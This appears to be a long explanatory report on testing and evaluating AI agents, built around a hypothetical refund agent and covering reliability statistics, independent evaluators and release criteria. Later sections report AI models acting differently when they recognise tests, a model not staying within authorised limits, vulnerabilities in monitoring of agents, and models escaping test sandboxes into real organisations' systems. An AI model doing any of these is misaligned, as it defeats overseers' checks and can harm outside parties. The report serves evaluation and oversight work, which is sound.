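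Zhang and colleagues then broke seven parts of the agent, one at a time. In six of the seven cases, the overall pass rate fell by only 1.7 to 5.9 percentage points, but the pass rate on tests of the broken part fell by 25 to 91 points. The shop should therefore report results for each part separately. Their harness also labels untested parts "uncovered" so that they can't make the total look better.

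Real defects were harder to catch than planted ones. One update stopped the ordering agent from placing some orders without confirmation, but the agent then failed to place confirmed orders in about half of the conversations. People discovered this by reading the conversations, because the part responsible had no tests. When Zhang and colleagues recreated two other old defects, their tests missed both. Tests of this type also preserve whatever the agent does now. If the expected values come from code with an incorrect 14-day limit, the tests will fail when somebody corrects the limit to 30 days.

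The middle layer uses mocks that replay recorded model replies. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a tool that saves an agent's exchanges with a model to a file, then returns the same replies in later tests, within milliseconds and without model charges. The shop could record 40 refund conversations and replay them after every change to the code. This would catch a bug that made the harness read "$80.00" as 8,000 dollars. It would not show the effect of a new prompt, because the model gave the recorded replies to the old one. The shop has to make new recordings after changing the prompt or the model, and someone has to check that the new replies are right.

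The top layer uses the real model and is the only layer that tests the prompt's effect, which existing agent projects rarely test. Boundary tests are useful here too. *AdaT²* (2026) reports an experiment with eight faults planted in an airline agent. The suite that AdaT² generated to test the limits of the agent's rules caught all eight, while two other suites caught six and five. Eight faults are too few to establish how good such suites are in general, and the AdaT² suite had more than three times as many tests as the suite that caught five.

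The three layers might take the following time and money if a live conversation lasts 73 seconds and costs an assumed $0.10 in model charges.

| Layer | When it runs | Running time | Model charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 exact tests | Every change | A few seconds | None |
| 40 recorded conversations | Every change | A few seconds | About $4 for each new set of recordings |
| 50 live conversations | Every night | About an hour, one at a time | $5 |
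| 680 live conversations with each of two versions | Before a major release | About 28 hours, or 1.4 hours with 20 at once | $136 |

More complex agents cost far more to run. Bhardwaj puts a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, which would raise the cost of the release comparison to between $6,800 and $20,400. Reviewing failures also takes time. If 10% of the 1,360 conversations fail, a person who spends three minutes reading each one will need nearly seven hours.

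Programmers save time by running only the tests that a change could affect, often using coverage records to see which tests execute the changed lines. This doesn't work for a change to a prompt, because every conversation uses the prompt. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares random selection with 13 strategies that choose benchmark tasks without running the agent first, using information such as the tasks' descriptions and estimated difficulty. As with any designed suite, testers can use the resulting scores to compare two versions, but not to measure how the agent treats ordinary customers.

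Some failures, such as sending a payment to a stranger, should block a release however high the pass rate is. Hundreds of runs without such a failure don't rule out one that happens once in 10,000 runs.

### Testing after a model update

Continuous integration runs tests when somebody changes the code, but a supplier can update a model without any change to the shop's code. Bhardwaj's paper opens with an agent that routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after a silent update. He gives no source, so the case is best read as an illustration. Detecting a fall that large would take only about 44 runs per version, so the shop's 50 nightly conversations would probably reveal it by Thursday morning. Detecting a fall from 93% to 91% would take about 2,900 runs per version. Combining several weeks of nightly results would help, but many customers would have used the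 new model by then.

If the supplier offers fixed versions of a model, testers should choose one and record its name with every result. Before the supplier withdraws that version, they can run the old and new models on the same tasks and make a paired comparison. Afterward, they have only the old model's saved results, and can't tell whether a lower score comes from the new model or from something else that changed, such as a website the agent uses.

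The AI judge that grades the conversations may change as well. A stricter judge would lower the agent's score even if the agent behaved as before. The shop can check for this by having the judge regrade the same saved conversations each night. Their text never changes, so if the pass rate moves by more than the judge's usual variation, the judge has changed.

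## How much a passed test suite can prove

Even if the refund agent passes every test in every layer, the shop doesn't know how often the agent will send money to a stranger. The shop can calculate an upper limit on that rate only if it chose the tests in a particular way and several assumptions hold.

### What Dijkstra's remark rules out

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". A passed test proves only that the program handled that input correctly on that occasion, so `next_date` could pass its whole suite and still be wrong about the year 2000.

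Taken literally, Dijkstra's remark is too strong. The newsletter article *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he discussed exceptions in the same essay. If a function has a finite set of inputs, a tester can try them all. There are about 3.65 million dates between the years 1 and 9999, and a computer can run `next_date` on every one in seconds. If a reliable calendar program agrees with every answer, the function has no wrong answers in that range.

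Nobody can do this with the refund agent, because the number of possible messages is practically unlimited and the model may answer the same message differently next time. But a team can still show that failures are rare. That doesn't require showing that the system has no defects, so it is consistent with Dijkstra's remark.

### Finding defects and estimating reliability

*Reliability* is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) compares testing for defects to driving practice, in which an instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres. Testing to estimate reliability is more like the driving exam, which should resemble ordinary driving.

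Boundary tests and forged emails help the shop find defects, while a random sample of real requests lets it estimate reliability. *Evaluating More with Less* accordingly uses separate measures for how well a method of choosing tests estimates an agent's success rate and how early it exposes the agent's failures.

The number of defects is a poor guide to reliability because some defects almost never cause a failure. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the defects each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such defects prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one defect that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

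Frequent failures also tend to appear first, so testing becomes less productive over time. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a command and control system whose developers fixed defects as they found them. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

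Tests designed to find defects can still help estimate the failure rate in real use if the tester corrects for how she chose them. If orders near the 30-day limit make up 0.05% of real requests but 5% of the tests, each of those tests should get a hundredth of the weight it would have in a simple average. This correction, called importance sampling, can't account for kinds of request that the suite leaves out.

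### Operational profiles

An *operational profile* describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) gives a procedure for building one, so that teams can divide their effort among a system's functions according to how much each is used. Slides by Musa (1999) show part of a telephone service's profile, in which 15% of operations involved processing a fax.

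A system's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates on each kind of input, weighted by each kind's share of use. The table shows invented figures for the refund agent in two months.

| Kind of request | Failure rate | Share in June | Share in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund | 0.1% | 90% | 55% |
| Order close to the 30-day limit | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Gift that somebody else bought | 5% | 2% | 30% |
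| **Overall failure rate** | | **0.35%** | **1.86%** |

The agent is the same in both months, but it fails five times as often in January because people are returning Christmas presents. Its failure rate could differ as much between two shops with different customers. Zhao therefore argues that a language model's reliability is always specific to particular users and conditions.

### The limit after a clean run

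Suppose a team draws *n* independent trials from the operational profile and sees no failures. If the true probability of failure in one trial is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

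p ≈ 3/n

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Daily failures at that limit, with a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But a company with only 1,000 clean trials can't rule out 3,000 failures a day.

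The shop tolerates one wrongful payment in 10,000 refund requests, so it needs about 30,000 clean conversations. At the earlier prices, these would cost about $3,000, which many shops could afford, and take 30 hours with 20 running at once. However, the agent has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. An agent that averages one wrongful payment in 10,000 conversations has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without one, while an agent that averages one in 100,000 has a 74% chance. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 conversations to support the same limit.

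### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a refund agent. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of testing without such a failure, or about 340,000 years.

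Two papers published in 1993 examined whether engineers could avoid such long tests. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. To see one failure, engineers would on average have to run one copy for 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

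Extrapolation doesn't save enough time either. Engineers can fit a curve to the falling failure rate as they remove defects, then predict the rate after further repairs. Butler and Finelli did this for six programs. For one of them, the curve reached the required level only after 23 repairs, and finding the 23rd defect alone would take about 340,000 years.

The benefit of voting among separately written versions of a program depends on how often the versions fail together. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Engineers also can't confirm independence by testing when failures are this rare. If the versions failed together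 once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably not show it.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier beliefs with new evidence. For an observer who starts with no information, a program that has run for *t₀* hours without failure has this chance of running for another *t*:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. Any greater confidence requires good reasons from outside the test.

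Those other reasons are weaker than engineers would like. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives an 11/12 (92%) probability that the next will succeed. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it still fell well short of what the most critical systems require.

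### What safety-critical industries add to testing

The aviation software standard that Littlewood and Strigini discuss sets no numerical limit on software errors, because its writers didn't have enough confidence in any method of estimating them. It recommends good development practices and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that these are not a sufficient demonstration, although demonstrating that software meets a numerical limit is impossible. The general safety standard IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing, most strongly for its most demanding level, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability that way.

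The British nuclear industry reduced the reliability it expected from software. Under its guidelines in the early 1990s, nobody was to assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 each time a safety system had to act. Plants that needed more safety had to get it from separate, redundant mechanisms.

Engineers can also put the critical function in a small, separate part that they can examine thoroughly. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* argues that formal proofs are practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. A safety case, a structured argument for why a system is safe enough, can combine the different kinds of evidence.

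The shop can do something similar by having ordinary code block every payment to an unverified customer. The model's mistakes then lead to a wrongful payment only if this code also fails, and the code is simple enough to test thoroughly. But the identity check must not depend on the model. If the code relies on the model's output to decide whether a customer is verified, one mistake by the model can make both protections fail.

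### Whether the assumptions hold for AI

The 3/n rule requires independent trials, so it can give too low a limit when tests are related. If the shop's 30,000 conversations were 6,000 situations in five wordings each, and the agent always treated all five alike, the limit would be 0.05%, not 0.01%. Agents can also carry information from one task to the next through memory or tools. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance of completing a number of future tasks without failure, but excludes such agent workflows because they violate its independence assumption.

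The operational profile also has to match future use. Zhao reports a trial of this approach with GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. The weighted average is 87% for users who ask nine questions of the first type for every one of the second, and 59% for users with the opposite mix.

Even a correct list of topics can leave out important differences in how customers write their messages. A calculator can ignore extra spaces in "17 + 25", but a language model's answer may depend on them. Zhao cites a study in which changing only the format of the prompt altered the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. The shop therefore has to sample customers' actual messages, including their odd punctuation, instead of testing one tidy version of each request.

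No operational profile can describe an attacker who keeps trying until something works. If one forged email in 50,000 makes the agent pay, a random sample of 30,000 conversations will probably miss it, but a thief who finds that email can send it every day. Reliability estimates therefore can't replace red teaming.

The system must also stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to become confident in the repaired program is to run it for a long time again. Strictly, the shop's count of clean trials returns to zero whenever someone edits the prompt or the supplier updates the model. Statistical methods can carry some evidence over to a new version, but only with an argument about how the versions are related.

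Finally, the oracle has to notice failures. If an AI judge passes a fraction *f* of the wrong replies, the limit rises to

3 / ((1 − f) · n)

With f = 0.20, a thousand apparently clean trials support a limit of 0.375% instead of 0.3%. This small correction assumes that the judge misses failures at random. If the judge always misses a certain kind of failure, more trials will never reveal it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers have made much longer tests possible, so doubts about the oracle and the test harness now matter more. Chen's faulty harness, which compared the reference solution with itself, would have produced clean trials in a test of almost any length.

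### Systems that behave differently under test

All these calculations also assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The pollution controls worked fully during the test and much less on the road. Repeating the laboratory test thousands of times would have measured emissions in the laboratory more precisely, but it would not have shown how much the cars polluted on the road.

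Some AI models can recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. A model can acquire this behaviour in training without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote to cheat emissions tests. In both cases, passing the tests supports a claim about real use only if the system's behaviour doesn't depend on whether it is being tested.

The Volkswagen case came to light after researchers measured emissions on the road. AI developers can likewise make their tests resemble real use as closely as possible. OpenAI researchers did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The model showed signs of recognising a test about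 as often as models did in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations.

### Forecasting failures before release

Williams and colleagues also used these conversations to forecast how often a model would misbehave after release. They fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, and made similar forecasts for earlier models retrospectively. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

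When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. In the categories where the two methods could be compared, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, against 54% for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Those prompts also came from real users but were not a representative sample, so the result supports the distinction between finding defects and estimating reliability.

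The predicted rates were less dependable. Most were within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but the researchers expected a behaviour they call "calculator hacking" in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, and it occurred in 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that responded differently. For GPT-5.4 overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, but they were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially.

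The study left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's models through its API, and conversations with attachments, so the results don't apply to them. An AI judge labelled both the simulated and the real conversations. If it consistently missed some kind of misbehaviour, the forecast and the later check would both be wrong but still agree.

A forecast for known misbehaviours doesn't cover kinds of failure that nobody has seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of such failures with a method from ecology, where researchers want to know how likely the next animal is to belong to a new species. The classic Good–Turing estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals seen. If four kinds of failure each occur exactly once in 1,000 refund conversations,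 the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind is about 4/1,000, or 0.4%.

Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. The limit remains valid however often the developer checks it, so she can stop testing as soon as it is low enough. On records of real coding agents, it was tighter than a limit based on the Good–Turing estimate, even one that made no allowance for repeated checks. The basic method still needs independent inputs from a fixed operational profile, although they describe extensions for tests drawn from a different mix of tasks and for imperfect judges. It also assumes that the risk of new kinds of failure can only fall during testing, which would not hold if a repair introduced a new fault.

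### The narrower claims that tests support

A passed test suite still has value. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini said that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing is practical. They rejected the common reading of their earlier paper as setting a universal limit of about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

Zhao gives an example of a claim that tests could support. A company accepts one version of a customer-support model for billing disputes only if the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5% per conversation. The claim specifies the customers, what counts as a serious failure, and which changes would require a new assessment. About 120 independent conversations with no serious failures would be enough to meet the limit. If the company estimated a failure rate of 1.8% with an upper limit of 2.9%, it should not accept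 the model yet, although the true rate might well be below 2.5%.

Researchers have not yet tested this approach as a whole, and Zhao says that applying it to agents needs further work because their actions change the conditions for later steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) calculates limits on the risk that an agent completes a dangerous multi-step task. It reanalyses a published evaluation but presents the result as a calculation that depends on stated assumptions, not as a finding about the systems.

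After 30,000 conversations with no wrongful payments, the shop could report that its agent, with its current model and prompt, probably makes fewer than one wrongful payment per 10,000 requests like those the shop received in June. The shop would need new evidence for January's customers, thieves with forged emails and the next version of the model.

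## Independent testers, release criteria and defect records

The strength of the shop's claim about its 30,000 clean conversations depends partly on who ran them. A developer who has spent six months building the agent may be tempted to dismiss a strange payment as a problem with the test. Someone also has to decide whether one wrongful payment in 10,000 is good enough for launch, and keep a record of what went wrong for people to consult a year later. Software organisations have long-standing routines for this work, and AI developers have begun to adopt some of them.

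### Degrees of independence

A developer who misread the refund policy when she wrote the code will probably misread it again when she writes the tests. A colleague may read it correctly, but he is working towards the same launch date. A separate test team with its own manager has less reason to worry about the date, and an outside company has less still. But outsiders know less about the product, and they might need a week just to learn that the shop uses "delivery" in two senses.

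NASA calls its form of outside checking *independent verification and validation* (IV&V). According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), the checkers need three kinds of independence from the developer. Technical independence means they choose their own methods and tools. Managerial independence means they decide what to examine, and they report to someone other than the developer's managers. Financial independence means the developer doesn't control their budget.

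Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), in *Defect evolution in a product line environment*, describe four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who checks the software | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Another organisation | Technical, managerial and financial |
| Modified | Another organisation that works closely with the developer | Technical and financial, with some loss of managerial independence |
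| Internal | The developer's own staff, under different managers from the programmers | All three kinds are weaker |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, under the same managers as the programmers | All three kinds are weaker |

AI companies use "embedded" differently. Their embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company.

### What NASA's outside reviewers found

NASA set up its independent verification programme after the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. In 1988, the National Research Council learned that the company that wrote the Shuttle's software had also verified it, and recommended that a separate organisation verify it instead.

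Zelkowitz and Rus examined what the outside contractor found in the Shuttle's flight software between 1988 and 1999. The contractor's staff read the requirements, the code and the developer's test results, but rarely ran the software. They filed 777 reports about possible problems. Most were about minor matters such as documentation, but 164 fell into the three most serious of five grades. Of these, 64 needed no change, and in 20 the contractor questioned the developer's own testing. The other 80 led to actual or proposed changes, including 13 for problems that could have endangered a mission or kept it from meeting its goals.

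Before 1988, Shuttle missions flew with nine software errors of the most serious grade. Afterwards they flew with only one, in code that never ran. This comparison is weaker evidence than the 80 changes, because NASA may have improved its software development in other ways at the same time, as Zelkowitz and Rus acknowledge. Each of the 80 changes came from an issue that the contractor raised, although the developer might eventually have found some of those issues without help. NASA's IV&V facility paid for Zelkowitz and Rus's study.

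The contractor's testing supplemented the developer's but could not have replaced it. In ten releases, the contractor raised 51 serious issues, while the developer of the main flight software found 1,095 defects of all kinds. The contractor's work cost about 3% of the Shuttle's software budget.

A controlled experiment would be more convincing than a comparison over time. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* describes one that NASA's Langley centre funded, in which only one of two development groups had an IV&V team. Zelkowitz and Rus say its results were similar to theirs, but the experiment was small. They also note that quantitative studies of IV&V are rare.

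### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final model and its unedited written reasoning. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR takes no payment for such work but receives free use of the models. METR therefore had a good deal of technical and financial independence, but OpenAI controlled what it could see and publish.

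Outside evaluators also find problems that developers have missed. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar result at OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. These exercises show that a fresh tester can be useful, but they don't measure how many vulnerabilities remain.

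In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise in response on 12 September. The table compares what followed, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

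| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees | Apollo Research (six people for four months), METR, Transluce (six weeks) and Goodfire |
| Access | Company hardware, offices and internal systems, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Models, data and staff that the two sides agree on for each assessment |
| Restrictions | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No access to the company's internal chat, and limits on which staff they can talk to |
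| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | Apollo must consider redactions, but OpenAI may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable |

The blogger thezvi welcomed OpenAI's agreements but argued that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR's first assessment covers one large training run, which is less than METR had proposed. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to the pledge, but Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

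### Cost, secrecy and dependence

Thorough independent testing is expensive. In 2014, NASA selected 17 projects for IV&V but could afford only 13. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. This is a good reason to treat METR's findings as a sample. The Shuttle's reviewers were also selective, concentrating on the most dangerous phases of flight.

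AI companies also worry that evaluators will leak trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. But the details a company most wants to hide, such as how it trained a model, may be the ones that explain a risk. Anthropic's compromise allows METR to object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

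Evaluators' dependence on the companies they examine is harder to remedy. The Shuttle's reviewers reported to NASA, which was the developer's customer and could refuse to fly the software. AI evaluators usually report to the company they are examining, which chose them and can decide not to invite them back. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

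Employees may also hesitate to talk to outsiders. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, the dismissals could discourage others from speaking freely.

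All these arrangements are voluntary, including the use of external auditors, which leading AI companies promised in an accord at the White House in September 2026. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and provides for annual audits from 2028. A legal duty can stop a company from cancelling its audits, but the auditor may still depend on the company for fees and information.

### Setting release criteria in advance

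A *release criterion* is a condition that a product must meet before it goes to users. The shop might require that every exact test passes, that 30,000 conversations produce no wrongful payment, and that no known defect could cost a customer money. It should set these conditions before seeing the results, because a manager close to the launch date can usually find a reason to accept 88% when she originally wanted 90%.

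The shop should also set the number of attempts in advance. Suppose the agent must pass at least 85 of 100 conversations, but its true pass rate is 80%. It would have about a 13% chance of passing by luck. If the team can make two trivial edits and try again after each, the chance that at least one attempt passes rises to about a third.

The Shuttle programme based its release criteria on how serious each problem was. Before the software flew, the developer had to resolve any problem that could cause an accident or ruin a mission. A lesser problem could wait for a later release if the crew had a workaround. The outside contractor then had to sign off that no critical issue remained unresolved.

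The closest AI counterpart is a *frontier safety framework*, a company's published policy on severe risks. METR's list of companies with such policies includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. A framework typically identifies dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and specifies the safeguards that a company needs when a model reaches a certain level. Unlike an ordinary quality threshold, this level marks when a model is capable enough to need stronger protection, rather than when it has malfunctioned.

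A company may need a long argument to show that a risk is acceptable, and the argument may be poor. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 discussed the danger of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automated research and development. Its evidence included a survey about use of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions. A numerical threshold would have the same problem if the number came from weak evidence.

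Test results sometimes stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This is good evidence that the tests influenced the decision, but it is evidence of a working release criterion only if OpenAI had decided beforehand how reliable the model had to be. Otherwise, different managers might have released the model after seeing the same results.

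### Who may waive a criterion

Waivers are sometimes sensible. If the agent fails a test because of a typo in its greeting, the shop may lose more by delaying the launch than by correcting the greeting next week. But somebody has to be responsible for the decision and record the reason.

NASA's rules allowed projects that qualified for independent verification and validation (IV&V) to go without it when money ran out. In 2009, the software for TDRS-K, a communications satellite, went without IV&V for this reason. The project did some extra checking of its own, which was independent technically but not managerially or financially. After launch, the flight software let noise from a gyro, an instrument that senses orientation, interfere with the satellite's operations. This caused a problem reaching the proper orbit, and ground controllers had to send a correction.

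The Inspector General acknowledged that an independent team might not have found the defect, but was more definite in criticizing the records. NASA had not required the project to note in its risk database that it had gone without IV&V. The software problem was also missing from the database, so teams with similar software could not easily learn from it. NASA agreed to require projects to assess and document the risk when they receive a waiver.

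AI companies generally write their own frameworks, judge whether they have met them and can change them. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A criterion that depends on competitors' progress gives the public less assurance than one that depends only on the model's safety, though a company can argue that pausing achieves little if a less careful rival continues.

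Someone outside the company could instead have the power to block a release. The Decoder reports that Amodei wants mandatory third-party testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could then block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk, much as aviation authorities do with aircraft. For OpenAI, the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that the nonprofit that controls safety decisions must be accountable for them. The shop can apply the same principle on a small scale by requiring a waiver from someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date.

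### Bug trackers and severity grades

A *bug tracker* is a database with a record for each problem. A useful record includes the version of the software, the steps that reproduce the failure, the expected and actual results, and the name of the person responsible. Teams also grade each problem by severity. The table shows the Shuttle's five grades with invented equivalents for the refund agent.

| Grade | Shuttle software | Refund agent |
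|---|---|---|
| 1 | Could cause loss of control, an explosion or another hazard | Pays strangers |
| 2 | Could prevent the mission from achieving its goals | Refuses every valid refund |
| 3 | Visible to the crew but no threat to safety or the mission | Asks twice for the order number |
| 4 | Invisible to the crew, such as a documentation error | Records the time of a refund in the wrong format |
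| 5 | A matter of programming style or maintenance | Has a confusing variable name in its harness |

A careful team can have a long list of open defects. The Shuttle programme's closed issues in the three most serious grades had stayed open for an average of 284 days, and one for 3,049. NASA often left harmless defects alone until it had another reason to change the same part of the software, because any change could introduce a new defect.

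After a serious failure, a team may carry out a *root-cause analysis* to find out how the defect got in and why no test caught it. The level 5 team does this after each wrongful refund.

### Records of AI faults and incidents

Public AI incident databases collect reports of harm, often from the press. They can show that similar failures keep happening at different companies. But an entry may lack the details an engineer would need to reproduce the failure, such as the exact model version or the full conversation.

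*AIFaultBench* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2026) is much closer to a bug tracker. It contains 770 real faults from 105 public AI software repositories, including machine-learning programs, agents and the infrastructure around them. Each record links the original report to the affected version of the code and to scripts for reproducing the fault. Building the collection took about 1,640 hours, or roughly two hours per fault.

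The researchers allowed up to three hours for each attempt to reproduce a fault and counted it as successful only if the failure occurred in all three runs. They reproduced 652 faults (84.7%). Of the other 118, 46 needed hardware, data, login details or other resources that they didn't have. The remaining 72 did not show the reported behaviour or were affected by changes in software versions or by random variation.

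The 84.7% is probably higher than a typical AI developer could achieve. Shah and colleagues began with 1,000 candidate reports and kept those with good descriptions, then used the developers' fixes as evidence that somebody had investigated each problem. Their collection therefore favours faults that someone could describe clearly and repair in code. It is much less likely to include a model's occasional tendency to give in to angry customers.

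METR has proposed that outsiders investigate failures of that kind by reading the transcripts, interviewing employees and studying whether the training conditions encouraged the behaviour. Such an investigation is the AI equivalent of root-cause analysis, and it requires far more access than a normal bug report does.

### Why a model's defect is harder to close

Suppose the agent gives refunds to 4% of angry customers who aren't entitled to them. A developer who reruns one of the reported conversations will usually see nothing wrong. When she does reproduce the failure, the cause could be the prompt, a passage the search step retrieved, or the model's training. She can change one of these at a time and compare failure rates, but each comparison needs many runs, and the model's weights contain no faulty line of code to find.

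Repairs can also have side effects. A stricter prompt may make the agent refuse to pay angry customers who are owed money. Retraining changes many weights and could affect replies on unrelated subjects. A shop that rents its model may not be able to retrain it. As with the identity check, ordinary code can block the payment, but angry customers may still get replies promising money they will never receive.

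A programmer can normally close a bug report when the failing test passes and the other tests still do, but the developer of the refund agent has to show that its failure rate has fallen. By the 3/n rule, 75 conversations without a failure, all with angry customers who aren't entitled to refunds, would only just rule out the old rate of 4%. She would need about 750 to show that the rate had fallen below 0.4%. Her defect record should therefore include the measured rate, the kinds of conversation she tested and the exact model version. The shop should reopen the record whenever the supplier updates the model.

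### Keeping tests away from live systems

A *test environment* is a separate copy of the systems that a product uses. Testers should run the refund agent with invented customers and a payment service that moves no money. If somebody connects the agent to the live payment service by mistake, a test request for a $900 refund might pay out real money.

In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' systems during misconfigured tests of their hacking abilities. OpenAI (2026) described an incident at Irregular, which tests its models. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The fictional target in one test had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had left supposedly sealed test environments and entered outside organisations' systems.

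An agent isolated in a sealed environment may behave differently than it would in real use. The UK's AI Security Institute allowed internet access in a cyber evaluation to make it more realistic, but did not clearly explain to the agents how they could use it. The institute later identified 19 events in which models from OpenAI and another company had gone beyond the limits of the test. It discovered the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour.

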